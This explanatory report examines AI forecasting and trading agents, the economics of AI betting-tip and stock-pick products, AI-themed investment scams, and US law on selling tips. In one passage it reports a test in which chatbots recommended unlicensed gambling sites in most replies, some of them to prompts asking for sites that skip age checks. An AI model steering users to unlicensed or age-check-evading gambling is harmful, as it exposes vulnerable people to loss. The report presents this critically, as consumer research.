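Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster who beats the price on a given score makes money on average by using the betting rule that matches that score, as long as the forecaster's own buying doesn't push the price up too much. They also prove that no essentially different rule has the same guarantee. The rule matters most for events with several possible outcomes and for long series of bets. On a single yes-or-no contract, an accurate forecaster can bet any amount on the side the forecast favours and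 expect a profit before costs.

They also give an example, for an event with three possible outcomes, in which a forecaster beats the market on the Brier score but loses money with the Kelly criterion. The last two columns show how many contracts each method buys. The Kelly figures are per dollar of wealth, and the proportional rule uses k = 2.

| Outcome | True chance | Price | Forecast | Kelly | Proportional rule |
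|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80 cents | 64% | 0.8 | 0.32 of No |
| B | 10% | 10 cents | 32% | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| C | 80% | 10 cents | 4% | 0.4 | 0.12 of No |

The forecast is very inaccurate, but the price is slightly worse because it implies an even higher probability for outcome A. The Kelly bettor spends 64 cents of each dollar on A, 32 cents on B and 4 cents on C, and gets back 72 cents on average. The proportional rule makes 14 cents on average, because its bet against A gains more than its bet against C loses.

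Whether the forecast in this example is more accurate than the price depends on the score used. The formula for a bettor's growth measures closeness to the truth by relative entropy. By that measure, the forecast is further from the truth than the price, so the formula correctly predicts that the Kelly bettor will lose. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain mistakes, such as giving outcome C a 4% chance, much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster should therefore check which score they beat the market on before deciding how to bet.

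Betting in proportion to the gap between forecast and price is dangerous when the forecasts are less accurate than the price, because the largest gaps are then often the largest mistakes. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five betting rules on the same archive of Polymarket forecasts from an AI agent. Staking $10 on every forecast that suggested a profit lost 10.7%, while staking in proportion to the gap lost 55.5%. The paper's own rule, which discards doubtful forecasts and stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, gained 15.9%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score, so the guarantee that Gu and colleagues proved did not apply.

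The 15.9% gain is weak evidence of an edge because it is the best of five results from a few dozen trades. The agent's real-money account had gained $53.92 over 20 predictions, which is too few to add much evidence.

### Newer models and a pilot that made money

Gu and colleagues also tested their rule on 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than any model in the real-money contests above. They simulated trades at the buying and selling prices available when each model made its forecast. The table splits the return per dollar staked into a part due to the model's accuracy relative to the market and a part due to the distance between its forecast and the price.

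| Model | Return | From accuracy | From distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +38.9% | +11.7 | +27.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0% | +12.3 | +16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7% | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +16.8% | −15.4 | +32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.2% | −65.0 | +64.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | −5.5% | −37.5 | +32.0 |

The top three were more accurate than the market by a margin that luck alone would rarely produce. This is the best sign in these trials that recent models can have an edge. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads here but lost 66% in KellyBench, probably because the tasks were so different. In KellyBench it had to build a forecasting program and manage its stakes against a bookmaker's margin, while here it only had to give probabilities, and a fixed rule placed the bets.

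The simulation generously assumes that every order goes through without moving the price, which matters most when the forecast and price are far apart. In one case, Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance that Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026, while a Yes contract cost 98 cents and a No contract cost 5 cents. The No contract won and returned 1,900%, but a real trader could have bought only as many contracts as were on offer at that price. The table also shows the better results of models tested with several prompts. GPT-5.5 returned 16.8% with one prompt, 7.3% with a second and −0.2% with a third, and a user would not have known in advance which to choose.

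To test the rule in real trading, Gu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro on Kalshi with $200 of real money for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent forecast markets due to close in 2 to 14 days, then placed orders to bring its holdings in line with the rule. It finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%, after paying $26.31 in fees. The largest fall along the way was 15.7%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the agent would have gained 24.2%.

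The agent made one of its best trades by noticing when an official figure was measured. The contract was on whether the US emergency oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, so a Yes cost only 12 cents. The agent noticed that the official weekly report measured the reserve at 7 a.m. on Friday, before the first deliveries could count, and bought 81 Yes contracts. The report came out the next day, and the agent sold them at 87 cents for a profit of $60.75. After losses on earlier bets in the same market, it made $45.65 in all. This market and one on presidential executive orders together produced $64.88, or 40% of the pilot's total profit, though the pilot traded 129 markets.

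These results are too few to prove an edge. Gu and colleagues report an annualized Sharpe ratio of 3.35, with a 90% interval from 0.90 to 6.12. But a ratio of 3.35 over 26 days gives a t-statistic of only about 0.9 by the usual formula, far below the conventional threshold of 2, so their interval is probably too narrow. They say they were not trying to establish reliable profits. They excluded types of market that language models tend to forecast badly, which a user could do too, and dropped one market because its rules were unclear. One of the five researchers works for Kalshi, which earns fees when people trade.

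The pilot also gives little reason to think profits would grow with the stake. Even with $200, only 236 of the agent's 396 orders were even partly filled. If a tip seller had sent the oil trade to 1,000 subscribers and each had tried to buy 81 contracts at about 12 cents, they would have needed 81,000 contracts, and most would have paid much more or got none.

### Who publishes results

Anyone whose agent reliably makes money has good reason to keep quiet about it, because others could copy a published method. Suppose 100 teams each test a trading agent, and ten of the agents have a real edge. If half of the unsuccessful teams publish but only one in ten of the successful ones does, 45 of the 46 published agents have no edge. A reader would conclude that about 2% of agents work, when the true figure is 10%.

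The organisers of public contests gain from attention whether or not the agents make money, so they have less reason to hide losses. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that AI trading arenas mostly lose money and run for short periods, and that many of their founders use them to launch other products. But organisers still choose when a contest ends, which can determine whether an agent shows a profit. In Prediction Arena, the Grok 4.20 account was up 15.5% on 6 February, down 4.4% on 14 February and down 20.0% on 9 March.

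The contests mostly test general-purpose models with standard prompts and public information. Consumer products often use the same models and information, so the results are much better evidence about those products than about trading firms with private data and fast connections. Such a firm might make money with AI and would be unlikely to enter a contest, but its profits would not help customers who cannot buy its picks.

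Researchers give up little money by publishing an edge that is real but small. If the Kalshi pilot could only ever make a few hundred dollars a month, a paper about it is probably worth more to an academic than the trades. Large, scalable edges should therefore go unpublished much more often than small ones, and a published profit is most believable when the researchers could not have earned much by keeping it secret.

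Vendors have an incentive to publish good results, since a good record attracts customers. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, report on four trading agents from their own company, Hygentra. From February to August 2026, the agents completed 2,627 trades and gained an average of 0.050% a trade after fees. Only 18% of the trades involved real orders, and the rest were simulated with an assumed cost of 0.09% for buying and selling. A real cost of 0.14% would have eliminated the profit.

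A seller could make the Hygentra results look much better without inventing anything. One agent lost an average of 0.043% a trade over 1,507 trades, while another gained 0.836% over 178. Weighting the four agents equally, instead of weighting all the trades equally, raises the average gain from 0.050% to 0.221% a trade. Naja and colleagues publish all these numbers and say that they do not prove a lasting edge, but a less careful seller could advertise only the best agent. Based on the average win and loss, the 0.050% gain is at most about 1.9 standard errors above zero even if the trades are treated as independent, which they are not, because they are in the same few cryptocurrencies. Barton and colleagues' report of heavy losses on their own platforms is more credible because it could put customers off.

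Making agents commit to their forecasts in public can limit selective reporting. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a system in which agents commit using digital fingerprints, like those some tip sellers publish, and a blockchain keeps the permanent record. The system scores forecasts against the market price instead of by profit, because profit also depends on timing and bet size. They calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and detecting 0.01 takes about four times as many. By comparison, the six models in Prediction Arena averaged 117 resolved positions each on Kalshi.

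An agent's owner can't delete bad forecasts from the blockchain record, but can enter many agents and advertise the best one. Some agents that never enter may also be better than any on the leaderboard, because entering would give away forecasts their owners could trade on.

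## How AI tip and betting products make money

AI agents have mostly lost money at live prices, but a company can still earn a steady income from selling their picks. Whether it needs the picks to be profitable depends on who pays it and for what. Suppose a customer follows an AI app's picks and stakes $50 on each of 20 bets a month. At odds of −110, the customer loses about $45 a month on average if the picks win 50% of the time, and gains about $31 if they win 54% of the time.

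The table shows the average monthly income from this customer under four arrangements. The second row assumes a bookmaker pays the app 30% of the customer's long-run losses, and the third uses Kalshi's 2025 fee on 50-cent contracts.

| Who earns the money | Coin-flip picks | Picks that win 54% | Coin-flip picks, twice as many bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| App with a $30 subscription | $30 | $30 | $30 |
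| App paid a share of losses | $14 | $0 | $27 |
| Exchange that charges a fee per trade | $35 | $35 | $70 |
| Bookmaker that takes the bets | $45 | −$31 | $91 |

None of the four earns more from this customer when the picks are good. Good picks can increase earnings only by keeping customers longer or bringing in new ones.

### Subscriptions

Even good picks don't keep subscribers for long, because one month of betting is mostly luck. A customer who places 20 bets a month covers a $30 monthly fee by winning at least 11 of them. That happens in 41% of months with coin-flip picks and in about 55% with picks that win 54% of the time. If every customer cancels after their first month with a net loss, a seller with no skill collects an average of $51 per customer and a skilled seller collects $67. The extra $16 per customer has to cover the work of finding better picks.

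A service can also make a good first impression through luck. In VICE's *Can AI Help You Make Money Sports Betting?*, a reporter followed several services for a week in early 2025 and finished £80 up on £100, largely because he won all 13 bets he took from DeepBetting, a French service that costs €29.99 a month. If each bet had the 67% chance that the odds implied for one of them, all 13 would win about once in 180 tries. DeepBetting's model gave that one bet a 75% chance, which would be a 12% edge on a match in Italy's top football league. By comparison, the bettors who exploited gaps between Pinnacle and other bookmakers made 3.6%.

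Annual plans let a seller collect a year's payment before the customer has had time to judge the product. Rithmm, an AI app for American sports, charges $29.99 a month or $239.99 a year for its basic plan. App Pricing Lab's *BettingPros* lists that app, which offers expert picks and AI predictions, at $29.99 a month but only $119.99 a year. A seller who offers a year for the price of four months may expect most monthly subscribers to leave within about four months, although that could be because an American football season isn't much longer.

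The edge a subscriber needs to cover the fee is

edge needed = monthly fee / (stake per bet × bets per month)

A subscriber who pays $30 a month and places 20 bets of $50 must earn 3% on the $1,000 wagered to cover the fee. At odds of −110, that means winning 54.0% of bets instead of the usual break-even rate of 52.4%. Someone who makes only four such bets a month needs a 15% return and a 60% win rate. Even if the service did win 54% of its picks, the subscriber would need about 5,900 bets to have a good chance of showing that its win rate is above 52.4%. At 20 bets a month, that would take more than 24 years and about $8,800 in fees.

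Other services charge much more, so their picks have to be better or their customers have to bet more:

| Service | Monthly price | Win rate needed, 20 bets of $50 a month | Win rate needed, 100 bets of $50 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rithmm, basic plan | $29.99 | 54.0% | 52.7% |
| MonsterGPT | $77 | 56.4% | 53.2% |
| Rithmm, top plan | $99.99 | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Leans.ai | $299 | 68.0% | 55.5% |

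The MonsterGPT price comes from *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, which describes MonsterGPT as a chatbot that gathers sports data from the web while a separate algorithm predicts winners. VICE found the Leans.ai price in early 2025.

The sellers' claims are modest. Rithmm gives no win rate in its App Store listing and calls its output "projections, not guarantees". Ricky Gold, the founder of Juice Reel, told VICE that his app's AI picks had won a little over 54% of the time for about a year and a half. At two picks a day, that would be roughly 1,100 bets, and a bettor who only breaks even at −110 odds would do at least as well by chance about one time in seven. The founder of Leans.ai, who uses an alias in case angry customers come looking for him, said his service's win rate was "just barely above" 52.4%, the break-even rate at those odds.

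When the reporter asked both founders why they sell their picks, they said their edge is small and takes a long time to add up. That answer is believable but discouraging for customers. If "just barely above" means a 53% win rate, an owner who bet $1,000 on each of Leans.ai's five daily picks would make about $21,600 a year, which is less than seven subscribers pay in fees. A subscriber who bet $50 on every pick would gain about $1,080 a year and pay $3,588 in fees. To cover the fees, they would have to stake about $166 on each of 1,825 bets. A small but real edge can therefore earn its owner more from subscriptions than from betting.

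Some sellers quote results that leave out the bookmaker's margin. Leans.ai accused its competitors of doing so on an earlier landing page, *Get AI Generated Sports Picks that Destroy Conventional Handicappers*, and claimed that including the margin would turn their results negative. The accusation comes from a rival, but it would be true of any seller who wins between 50% and 52.4% of their bets.

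Subscription sellers have less reason than bookmakers to encourage betting, because a flat fee does not rise when the customer bets more. They still have some reason to, since the fee is easier to justify for a heavy bettor. A customer who doubles the stake to make a subscription worthwhile loses another $45 a month if the picks are worthless. Some apps also charge more for heavier use. Rithmm limits how often subscribers can consult Scout, its AI analyst, and offers four times the allowance on its $99.99 plan.

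A flat fee for stock picks takes a larger share of a small account. A service that costs $30 a month takes 7.2% a year from someone with $5,000 invested, so the picks need more than 7.2% of annual alpha before trading costs. For someone with $100,000 invested, they need more than 0.36%. Small investors are therefore the least likely to benefit from a cheap service, even though they are its natural customers.

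### Marketplaces for other people's bets

Juice Reel also sells access to what its successful users are betting on. Users connect their betting accounts, so the app records every bet. App Pricing Lab's *Juice Reel* lists prices for this access from $1.99 to $49.99. In its app store listing, which MWM's *Juice Reel* reproduces, the company calls fake records the biggest problem in the picks industry. Connecting accounts largely solves that problem, but with many users, the most successful may still have just been lucky.

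OddsJam charges $449.99 a month for picks copied from traders that its software selects on Kalshi, Polymarket and similar exchanges. As with copy trading, these traders have not necessarily chosen to sell anything, but the customer trades after they have moved the price. A customer who stakes $50 per trade would need 180 copied trades a month at a 5% edge to pay for the subscription.

### Referral fees and trading commissions

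Bookmakers can pay affiliates, the tipsters who send them customers, either a fixed sum per customer or a share of what the customer goes on to lose. A tipster paid a fixed sum needs people to sign up but earns the same however they do afterwards. A share of losses gives the tipster a reason to prefer bad picks, especially accumulators. If the customer in the first table put the same $1,000 a month into random seven-match accumulators at the margin of the Nigerian bookmaker studied earlier, they would lose an average of $389 a month, and a tipster with a 30% share would receive $117 of it.

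Some apps also charge a subscription. Predictions' *Betting Tips* costs $19.99 a month and shows bookmakers' offers and free bets alongside its human tipsters' picks. It refers to "licensed betting partners", so it probably earns referral fees as well. AI makes this business cheaper to run, because a free app can produce picks on every match at almost no cost and needs only a few users to open a betting account. Outlier, a research and odds-comparison app, states that it earns nothing from bookmakers or affiliates, and Rithmm states that it has no affiliation with any operator. A seller without such ties has one less reason to give bad advice, but may still lack an edge.

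Platforms that charge commissions earn money from trading rather than from customers' losses. The memecoin platform DX Terminal Pro, for example, charged roughly $460,000 in swap fees while its median vault lost half its stake. US brokers that charge no commission often receive payments from the trading firms that execute their customers' orders, so their income also grows with trading.

Suppose a broker earns 0.02% of the value of each trade and offers an AI agent that manages $10,000. If the agent replaces the whole portfolio every trading day, the broker earns about $1,000 a year, or a tenth of the account. If it does so once a month, the broker earns $48 a year. The broker loses income when a customer runs out of money, so its best customer is one who trades often and loses slowly.

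Sire, another service described in *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, sells customers shares in a pool of bets that AI agents place through a crypto wallet. The pool works like a small fund, so customers don't compete with one another for the same odds. But if the operator takes a share of profits, an unskilled operator could earn that share too, as Foster and Young showed for fund managers.

### Assistants run by the house

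FanDuel, a large American bookmaker, has a chatbot called AceAI in its app. According to *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, the chatbot helps users build bets that win only if more than one thing happens, such as Argentina winning a match and Lionel Messi scoring in it. FanDuel takes these bets itself, so it gains when the customer loses.

As with other accumulators, the bookmaker's margin usually grows with each part added. If each part has a 50% chance of winning at odds of −110, a $50 bet loses $2.27 on average with one part and $8.49 with four.

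These figures are only a guide to what AceAI's users lose. Messi is more likely to score in a match that Argentina wins, so a bookmaker sets a separate price for a bet that combines the two and can choose whatever margin it likes.

A bookmaker's assistant is very unlikely to give users an edge over the bookmaker. If the company's models find a bet whose odds are too generous, the company can correct the odds at no cost instead of recommending the bet and paying out on it. The assistant can still help users find a bet quickly or understand how it works. FanDuel has some reason to avoid giving terrible advice, since customers who lose their money too fast may not come back. But its revenue doesn't fall if the advice is worthless, as long as people enjoy using the assistant.

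A trading agent that a broker offers to its own customers may not have the same conflict. A broker that sends orders to an exchange earns money from trading volume, whether its customers win or lose. But a broker that takes the other side of its customers' trades, as some currency brokers do, gains when they lose, like FanDuel. Customers therefore have reason to find out which kind of broker they are using before letting its agent place orders.

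### Tools that compare odds or summarise filings

Some products, such as odds-comparison tools, work without a secret signal. They show which bookmaker offers the best price on a bet the customer already wants to make. Moving from −110 to −105 lowers the break-even win rate from 52.4% to 51.2%. A customer who picks at random and wins half of their $50 bets saves an average of about $1.08 per bet, so 28 bets a month cover a $30 monthly fee.

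Adverse selection hardly applies to tools that compare bookmakers' odds, because buyers can check their quality. If the tool lists a bookmaker's odds as −105 and the bookmaker is offering −110, the customer can see within seconds that the tool is wrong. The seller also gives up nothing by selling, since a price comparison is worth only what each person saves on their own bets. Similarly, a program that summarises company filings saves hours of reading, and the reader can check the summary against the filing. If the program also gives a "buy" rating, that rating is a tip, and adverse selection becomes a concern again.

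The more expensive comparison tools look for mistakes in bookmakers' odds. OddsJam charges $499.99 a month for its top plan, and Outlier charges $79.99. Both offer arbitrage, which means betting on both sides of a match with different bookmakers at odds that guarantee a profit. If one bookmaker offers +105 on a team (a $105 win for $100 staked) and another offers +100 on its opponent, stakes of $48.78 and $50 return $100 whichever team wins. The gain is $1.22, so a customer betting on this scale needs about 410 such pairs a month to cover OddsJam's fee and 66 to cover Outlier's.

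An arbitrage opportunity disappears as customers use it, unlike a better price on an ordinary bet. OddsJam advertises to "100,000+ sports fans, analysts, and fantasy players", but each alert may be useful to only the first few who act on it. Bookmakers also limit how much customers can bet if they regularly take mistaken odds. Customers of these tools are buying speed more than information, and it is again fair to ask why the owner doesn't use the product alone.

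Many apps mix the two kinds of product. Juice's *Sports Betting Research*, which has no connection to Juice Reel's picks, compares odds across 18 bookmakers and has three leading AI models analyse a screenshot of the user's bet. The odds comparison is useful to anyone, but users can consult the AI models directly. Rithmm and Outlier also show how often a player has recently beaten the line on a particular statistic. These figures are accurate but weak evidence, since a rate over ten games has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

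### General chatbots

People mostly pay for ChatGPT for reasons other than betting tips, so OpenAI would lose little if its tips were worthless and gain little if they were good. When a dedicated seller offers a tip instead of betting on it, that can be a sign that the tip is weak. The same isn't true when ChatGPT offers a tip on Manchester City, because OpenAI isn't choosing between betting on the tip and selling it.

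The tip is probably worth little anyway because everyone has access to the same model. Stuart Simms, who runs the company that owns the odds-comparison site Oddschecker, told VICE that ChatGPT in effect gives the betting market's consensus view. ChatGPT can also make plain errors, such as recommending that the reporter back Josh Koroma to score for Portsmouth, a club he hadn't played for since 2023.

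Bettors who do well with general chatbots seem to use them to build their own models. In *Two Kinds Of Bettors* (Edelstein, 2026), the analyst Justin Herzig describes using AI to test a theory about golf on nearly 120,000 player rounds, which produced three to five promising bets per tournament. A test like this used to take weeks and now takes hours, so more people can find a small edge, or a pattern that is only luck. Edelstein tried three questions of his own in ChatGPT, which took about an hour each, and found little he could bet on.

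Edward Golden, founder of the handicapping group Right Angle Sports, told Edelstein that his group was "definitely using it" but would not go into specifics. Someone with a useful method would probably keep the details private.

A chatbot's maker does not earn more when a user bets more, unless it sells advertising or referrals. But gambling companies can influence the chatbot's answers without paying the maker. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports a two-week test of seven chatbots in ten European countries, in which three-quarters of replies recommended gambling sites without a European licence. Paulo Dimas, who heads a Portuguese research organisation, blames the volume of promotional pages in the models' training data. The reporters asked about online casinos, not match picks, and some of their prompts asked for sites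 that skip age checks, so the figure overstates how often an ordinary user would see such recommendations. Still, promotional pages for tip sellers and brokers could influence chatbots' answers in the same way.

Users may trust AI answers about investing more than they should. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* describes a survey by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking about it. In the survey, 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on what an AI tool told them, and 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

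### AI as the lure in investment fraud

Some sellers of AI signals can make money without producing any signals. On 29 September 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued two platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, over schemes that it says cost investors more than $15 million. According to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026), TSAI Pro rented out "AI" trading bots and its customers lost over $2.5 million. The SEC alleges that neither platform made any trades. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

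Cryptoaiml took the other $12.5 million from more than 300 people, an average of around $40,000 each. According to the complaint described in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026), the operators ran WhatsApp groups where they posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and as an adviser at Raymond James, a brokerage. They advertised AI signals with a "98% accuracy rate" and promised to bear up to 90% of members' trading risks. Investors saw their balances grow on a dashboard. When they tried to withdraw, the operators told them their accounts were frozen and demanded more money to unlock them.

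The accuracy claim alone should have exposed the scheme. A trader who won 98% of even-money bets and sized them by the Kelly criterion would typically turn $1,000 into $1 billion in about two dozen bets, if the bets never moved the price, and would have no need to recruit strangers on WhatsApp. The promise to cover losses is also worthless when the person making it holds the money.

The AI signals served to make people comfortable sending money. The SEC (2025) brought a similar case in December 2025 against three fake trading platforms and four "investment clubs", which it accused of taking $14 million. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Crypto Firms in $14m Investment Scam*, the clubs first shared tips they described as AI-generated, then directed members to the platforms after gaining their trust. Free tips can build trust even if they are no better than coin flips, because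 some members will see a winning run. Fraudsters earn nothing from the tips themselves, so the usual comparison between a subscription fee and the owner's profit from trading doesn't apply.

UK reports of investment fraud that mention suspected use of AI rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, according to Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*, which covers figures the FCA published in November 2026. Part of the increase may be because victims have become quicker to suspect AI. The reports also include other uses of AI, such as fake videos of celebrities. Reports that mention AI are still a small share of the total. Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* counts 34,673 reports of investment fraud in the calendar year 2025. Across all investment fraud, the average victim lost £28,188 in 2025/26.

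The FCA (2026) also found that a third of UK adults had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. Among people under 35, 74% thought they could spot an AI investment scam, but only 38% would check that a firm was authorised before investing, compared with 73% of people over 65. The check has to use the regulator's own register and the contact details listed there. Cryptoaiml, for example, filed a notice with the SEC that named an executive who does not appear to exist, then showed investors the filing as proof of SEC certification.

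## Laws on selling investment tips and betting picks

In the United States, someone convicted of cheating investment clients can legally sell share tips to thousands of subscribers without a licence, as long as every subscriber gets the same tips. Sellers of investment advice generally need a licence only if the advice is personal or they control customers' money. Other laws ban particular kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a track record or hiding that a company paid the seller to recommend its shares, but none requires sellers to show that their tips work.

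### Newsletters and the publisher exclusion

The main US law on investment advice is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It covers anyone in the business of advising others for pay, in person or in writing, on the value of securities (such as shares and bonds) or on whether to buy or sell them. Advisers must register, keep records and deal honestly with their clients. The Act excludes publishers of a genuine newspaper or "business or financial publication of general and regular circulation". For decades the SEC argued that the exclusion did not cover newsletters that mainly recommend shares.

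Christopher Lowe ran a registered investment advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because he had been convicted of taking a client's money, tampering with evidence of fraud and stealing from a bank. He kept publishing newsletters, the main one with 3,000 to 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that he could continue, but for different reasons.

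Five of them ruled that the newsletters fell within the exclusion. Every subscriber received the same advice, so it was impersonal. Nobody suggested that Lowe was promoting shares he owned, so the newsletters were genuine. His convictions did not matter because "bona fide" describes the publication, not the publisher. Lowe had promised two issues a month and produced eight in 15 months, but the majority still counted the newsletters as regular because he had not timed them to market events.

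That last condition could matter for AI products. An app that sends a list of picks every Monday fits the exclusion easily, but one that sends an alert whenever a share jumps looks more like the bulletins "issued from time to time in response to episodic market activity" that the majority said were not covered.

The other three justices, led by Byron White, thought that Lowe was an investment adviser but that the First Amendment did not allow the government to stop him from publishing. White pointed out that about 750 people and firms registered in the Act's first year, and 165 of them said they sold only uniform publications. He concluded that the SEC had assumed from the start that the Act covered newsletters. The majority replied that some publishers may have found it useful to register without being required to.

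The SEC offered no evidence that Lowe's tips were bad, and neither opinion depended on whether they made money. Registration would have kept out a dishonest adviser, but it was not designed to test how well advisers forecast.

### Trading on one's own tips

Scalping means buying a share, recommending it, and selling once followers have pushed up the price. The profit comes from the followers' buying, so the tip doesn't have to be right.

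The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on scalping in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The firm mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year, or about $90,000 in total. Six times in 1960, it bought shares in a company shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment, then sold them at a profit soon after the price rose. If the firm had bought $100,000 of shares each time and its subscribers had raised the price by 5%, scalping would have added $30,000 to its income that year, even if it had no skill in choosing shares.

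The lower courts refused to act because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court ruled that the SEC did not have to prove either and could make the firm disclose its trading. Disclosure was necessary even if the firm sincerely believed in its advice, because a hidden interest can influence advisers without their noticing.

The Court did not forbid advisers to trade in the shares they recommend. Openly holding a share can be a sign that the adviser is sincere, and the harm comes from secretly planning to sell it.

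The *Capital Gains* case concerned a registered adviser, and since *Lowe* many newsletter publishers have not had to register. The majority in *Lowe* thought the law could still apply to a scalping publisher, because a publication that promotes its owner's shares would not be disinterested and so would lose the exclusion. They thought the government could also use the mail-fraud law or Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on deception in securities trading. Rule 10b-5 requires proof that the seller deceived people knowingly or recklessly.

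White thought the first route was circular, because the SEC would need to see a publisher's holdings to learn whether the publisher is disinterested, but the Act lets it demand them only from someone it already knows to be an adviser. The Supreme Court's majority did not really answer this objection. Scalping by a newsletter is illegal, but in practice the SEC has difficulty detecting it without a complaint or suspicious trading.

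A seller may also recommend a share because its issuer is paying for the recommendation. Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it illegal to describe a security for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer without disclosing the payment and its amount. It applies to everyone, including publishers and celebrities. In 2022 Kim Kardashian paid $1.26 million to settle SEC charges over an Instagram post about a crypto token. She had marked the post as an advertisement but had not said that she was paid $250,000 for it.

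Section 17(b) doesn't cover a tip seller who profits by owning the share; the rules on scalping apply instead. Section 17(b) also doesn't cover bookmakers' payments to affiliates, because a bet with a bookmaker is not a security.

### Futures advice and free speech

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date, and related products. People paid to advise on them are "commodity trading advisors" and must normally register with the CFTC. Until 2000, the CFTC also applied this rule to small publishers. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, these publishers had to keep subscriber lists ready for inspection, and publishing without registration could bring a fine of up to $500,000 and five years in jail.

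Several publishers challenged the rule, and Judge Ricardo Urbina of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them in *Taucher v. Born* (1999). He applied a distinction that White had drawn in *Lowe*. The government may license people who exercise judgment for a particular client in light of that client's needs, because they are practising a profession. Someone who offers the same advice to anyone who wants it is speaking to the public, and requiring that person to register first is a "prior restraint", which US courts almost never allow.

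One of the publishers, Robert Miner, also sold software that gave buy and sell signals. Users entered past prices and a few settings, and anyone who entered the same numbers got the same result. The software collected no information about users' savings or goals, and it could not place trades. Urbina contrasted these products with those in a 1997 case, in which another federal court had upheld the registration requirement for a seller who also offered telephone advice and a service that placed customers' trades.

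The CFTC dropped the registration requirement the next year. Its *Exemption From Registration as a Commodity Trading Advisor* (2000) exempts advisors who neither control clients' accounts nor base their advice on a client's positions or circumstances. These advisors must still obey the bans on fraud and deceptive advertising and the rules on advertising simulated results, and they may not handle clients' funds.

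Because these bans target false statements, they can survive a free-speech challenge more easily than registration requirements can. Urbina cited an appeal court's view that an advertisement is separate from the publication it promotes. An advertisement for fully protected picks can therefore get much less protection than the picks themselves. The government cannot easily stop someone from selling worthless picks, but it can punish the seller for falsely claiming that the picks won 70% of the time.

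Exempt publishers generally don't have to tell the CFTC that they exist. A 2007 Federal Register notice says that only advisers already registered with the SEC have to file a notice to claim their exemption. The CFTC therefore cannot supply the missing count of how many people started selling picks.

An older CFTC guide, *Industry Oversight*, describes another exemption, which lets people give personal advice without registering if they have advised no more than 15 others in the past 12 months and do not present themselves to the public as advisors. Because a signal loses value as more people use it, the sellers most likely to have one worth buying may keep few clients and so be the ones regulators see least.

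### Chatbots that tailor their answers

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer to "Is this share a good buy?" resembles a newsletter. One that asks for the user's age, savings and holdings before recommending a trade is harder to classify. *Lowe* and *Taucher* don't settle the question, because both concerned advice that was identical for every customer.

The CFTC's examples from 2000 are a useful guide, although they concern futures and the CFTC says they are not statements of law.

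| What the advisor does | Must register? |
|---|---|
| Sends every client the same daily instructions, based on a computerized trading system | No |
| Gives different advice to users who choose farm futures and users who choose financial futures | No |
| Answers questions at a seminar without learning anything about the people who ask | No |
| Asks people at a seminar about their finances, then gives each a different recommendation | Yes |
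| Collects clients' financial details and sends similar advice to clients with similar profiles | Yes |
| Watches a client's positions and bases advice on them | Yes |

Under this approach, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and still be exempt, but it loses the exemption when its advice depends on the user's finances. Two commenters on the draft rule asked for a broader exemption for interactive websites and for advisors with no direct knowledge of their clients. The CFTC refused because the medium is mostly irrelevant to whether someone is exercising judgment for a client.

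The argument for treating a chatbot that tailors its advice as a publisher starts from Miner's software. The company offers one program to the public, doesn't know its users, and leaves them to decide what to type and whether to trade. No employee considers any user's affairs. Free-speech law has also moved in the company's favour. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, which weakens the distinction that White drew and Urbina relied on.

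The case against is stronger for products designed to collect personal information. Miner's program gave identical results for identical inputs, but so does any questionnaire that assigns people to portfolios, and the SEC treats "robo-advisers", which use such questionnaires, as investment advisers. Urbina also relied on the finding that the software asked for no personal information. In *Lowe*, the trial judge had banned Lowe from advising subscribers by telephone, and Lowe did not contest that ban on appeal. A chatbot that discusses someone's portfolio is more like Lowe's telephone advice than his newsletter.

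The law is less clear for general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users may volunteer details of their finances, and the company can argue that it is not in the business of giving investment advice. That argument gets weaker if the company advertises the chatbot for investing or connects it to brokerage accounts.

An adviser owes its clients loyalty and must disclose its conflicts of interest, as *Capital Gains* requires. A company that wants to avoid these duties has a reason to keep its advice generic. A seller of generic advice can still recommend staking "2% of your savings", but can't take into account that a customer has debts or already owns too much of the same share.

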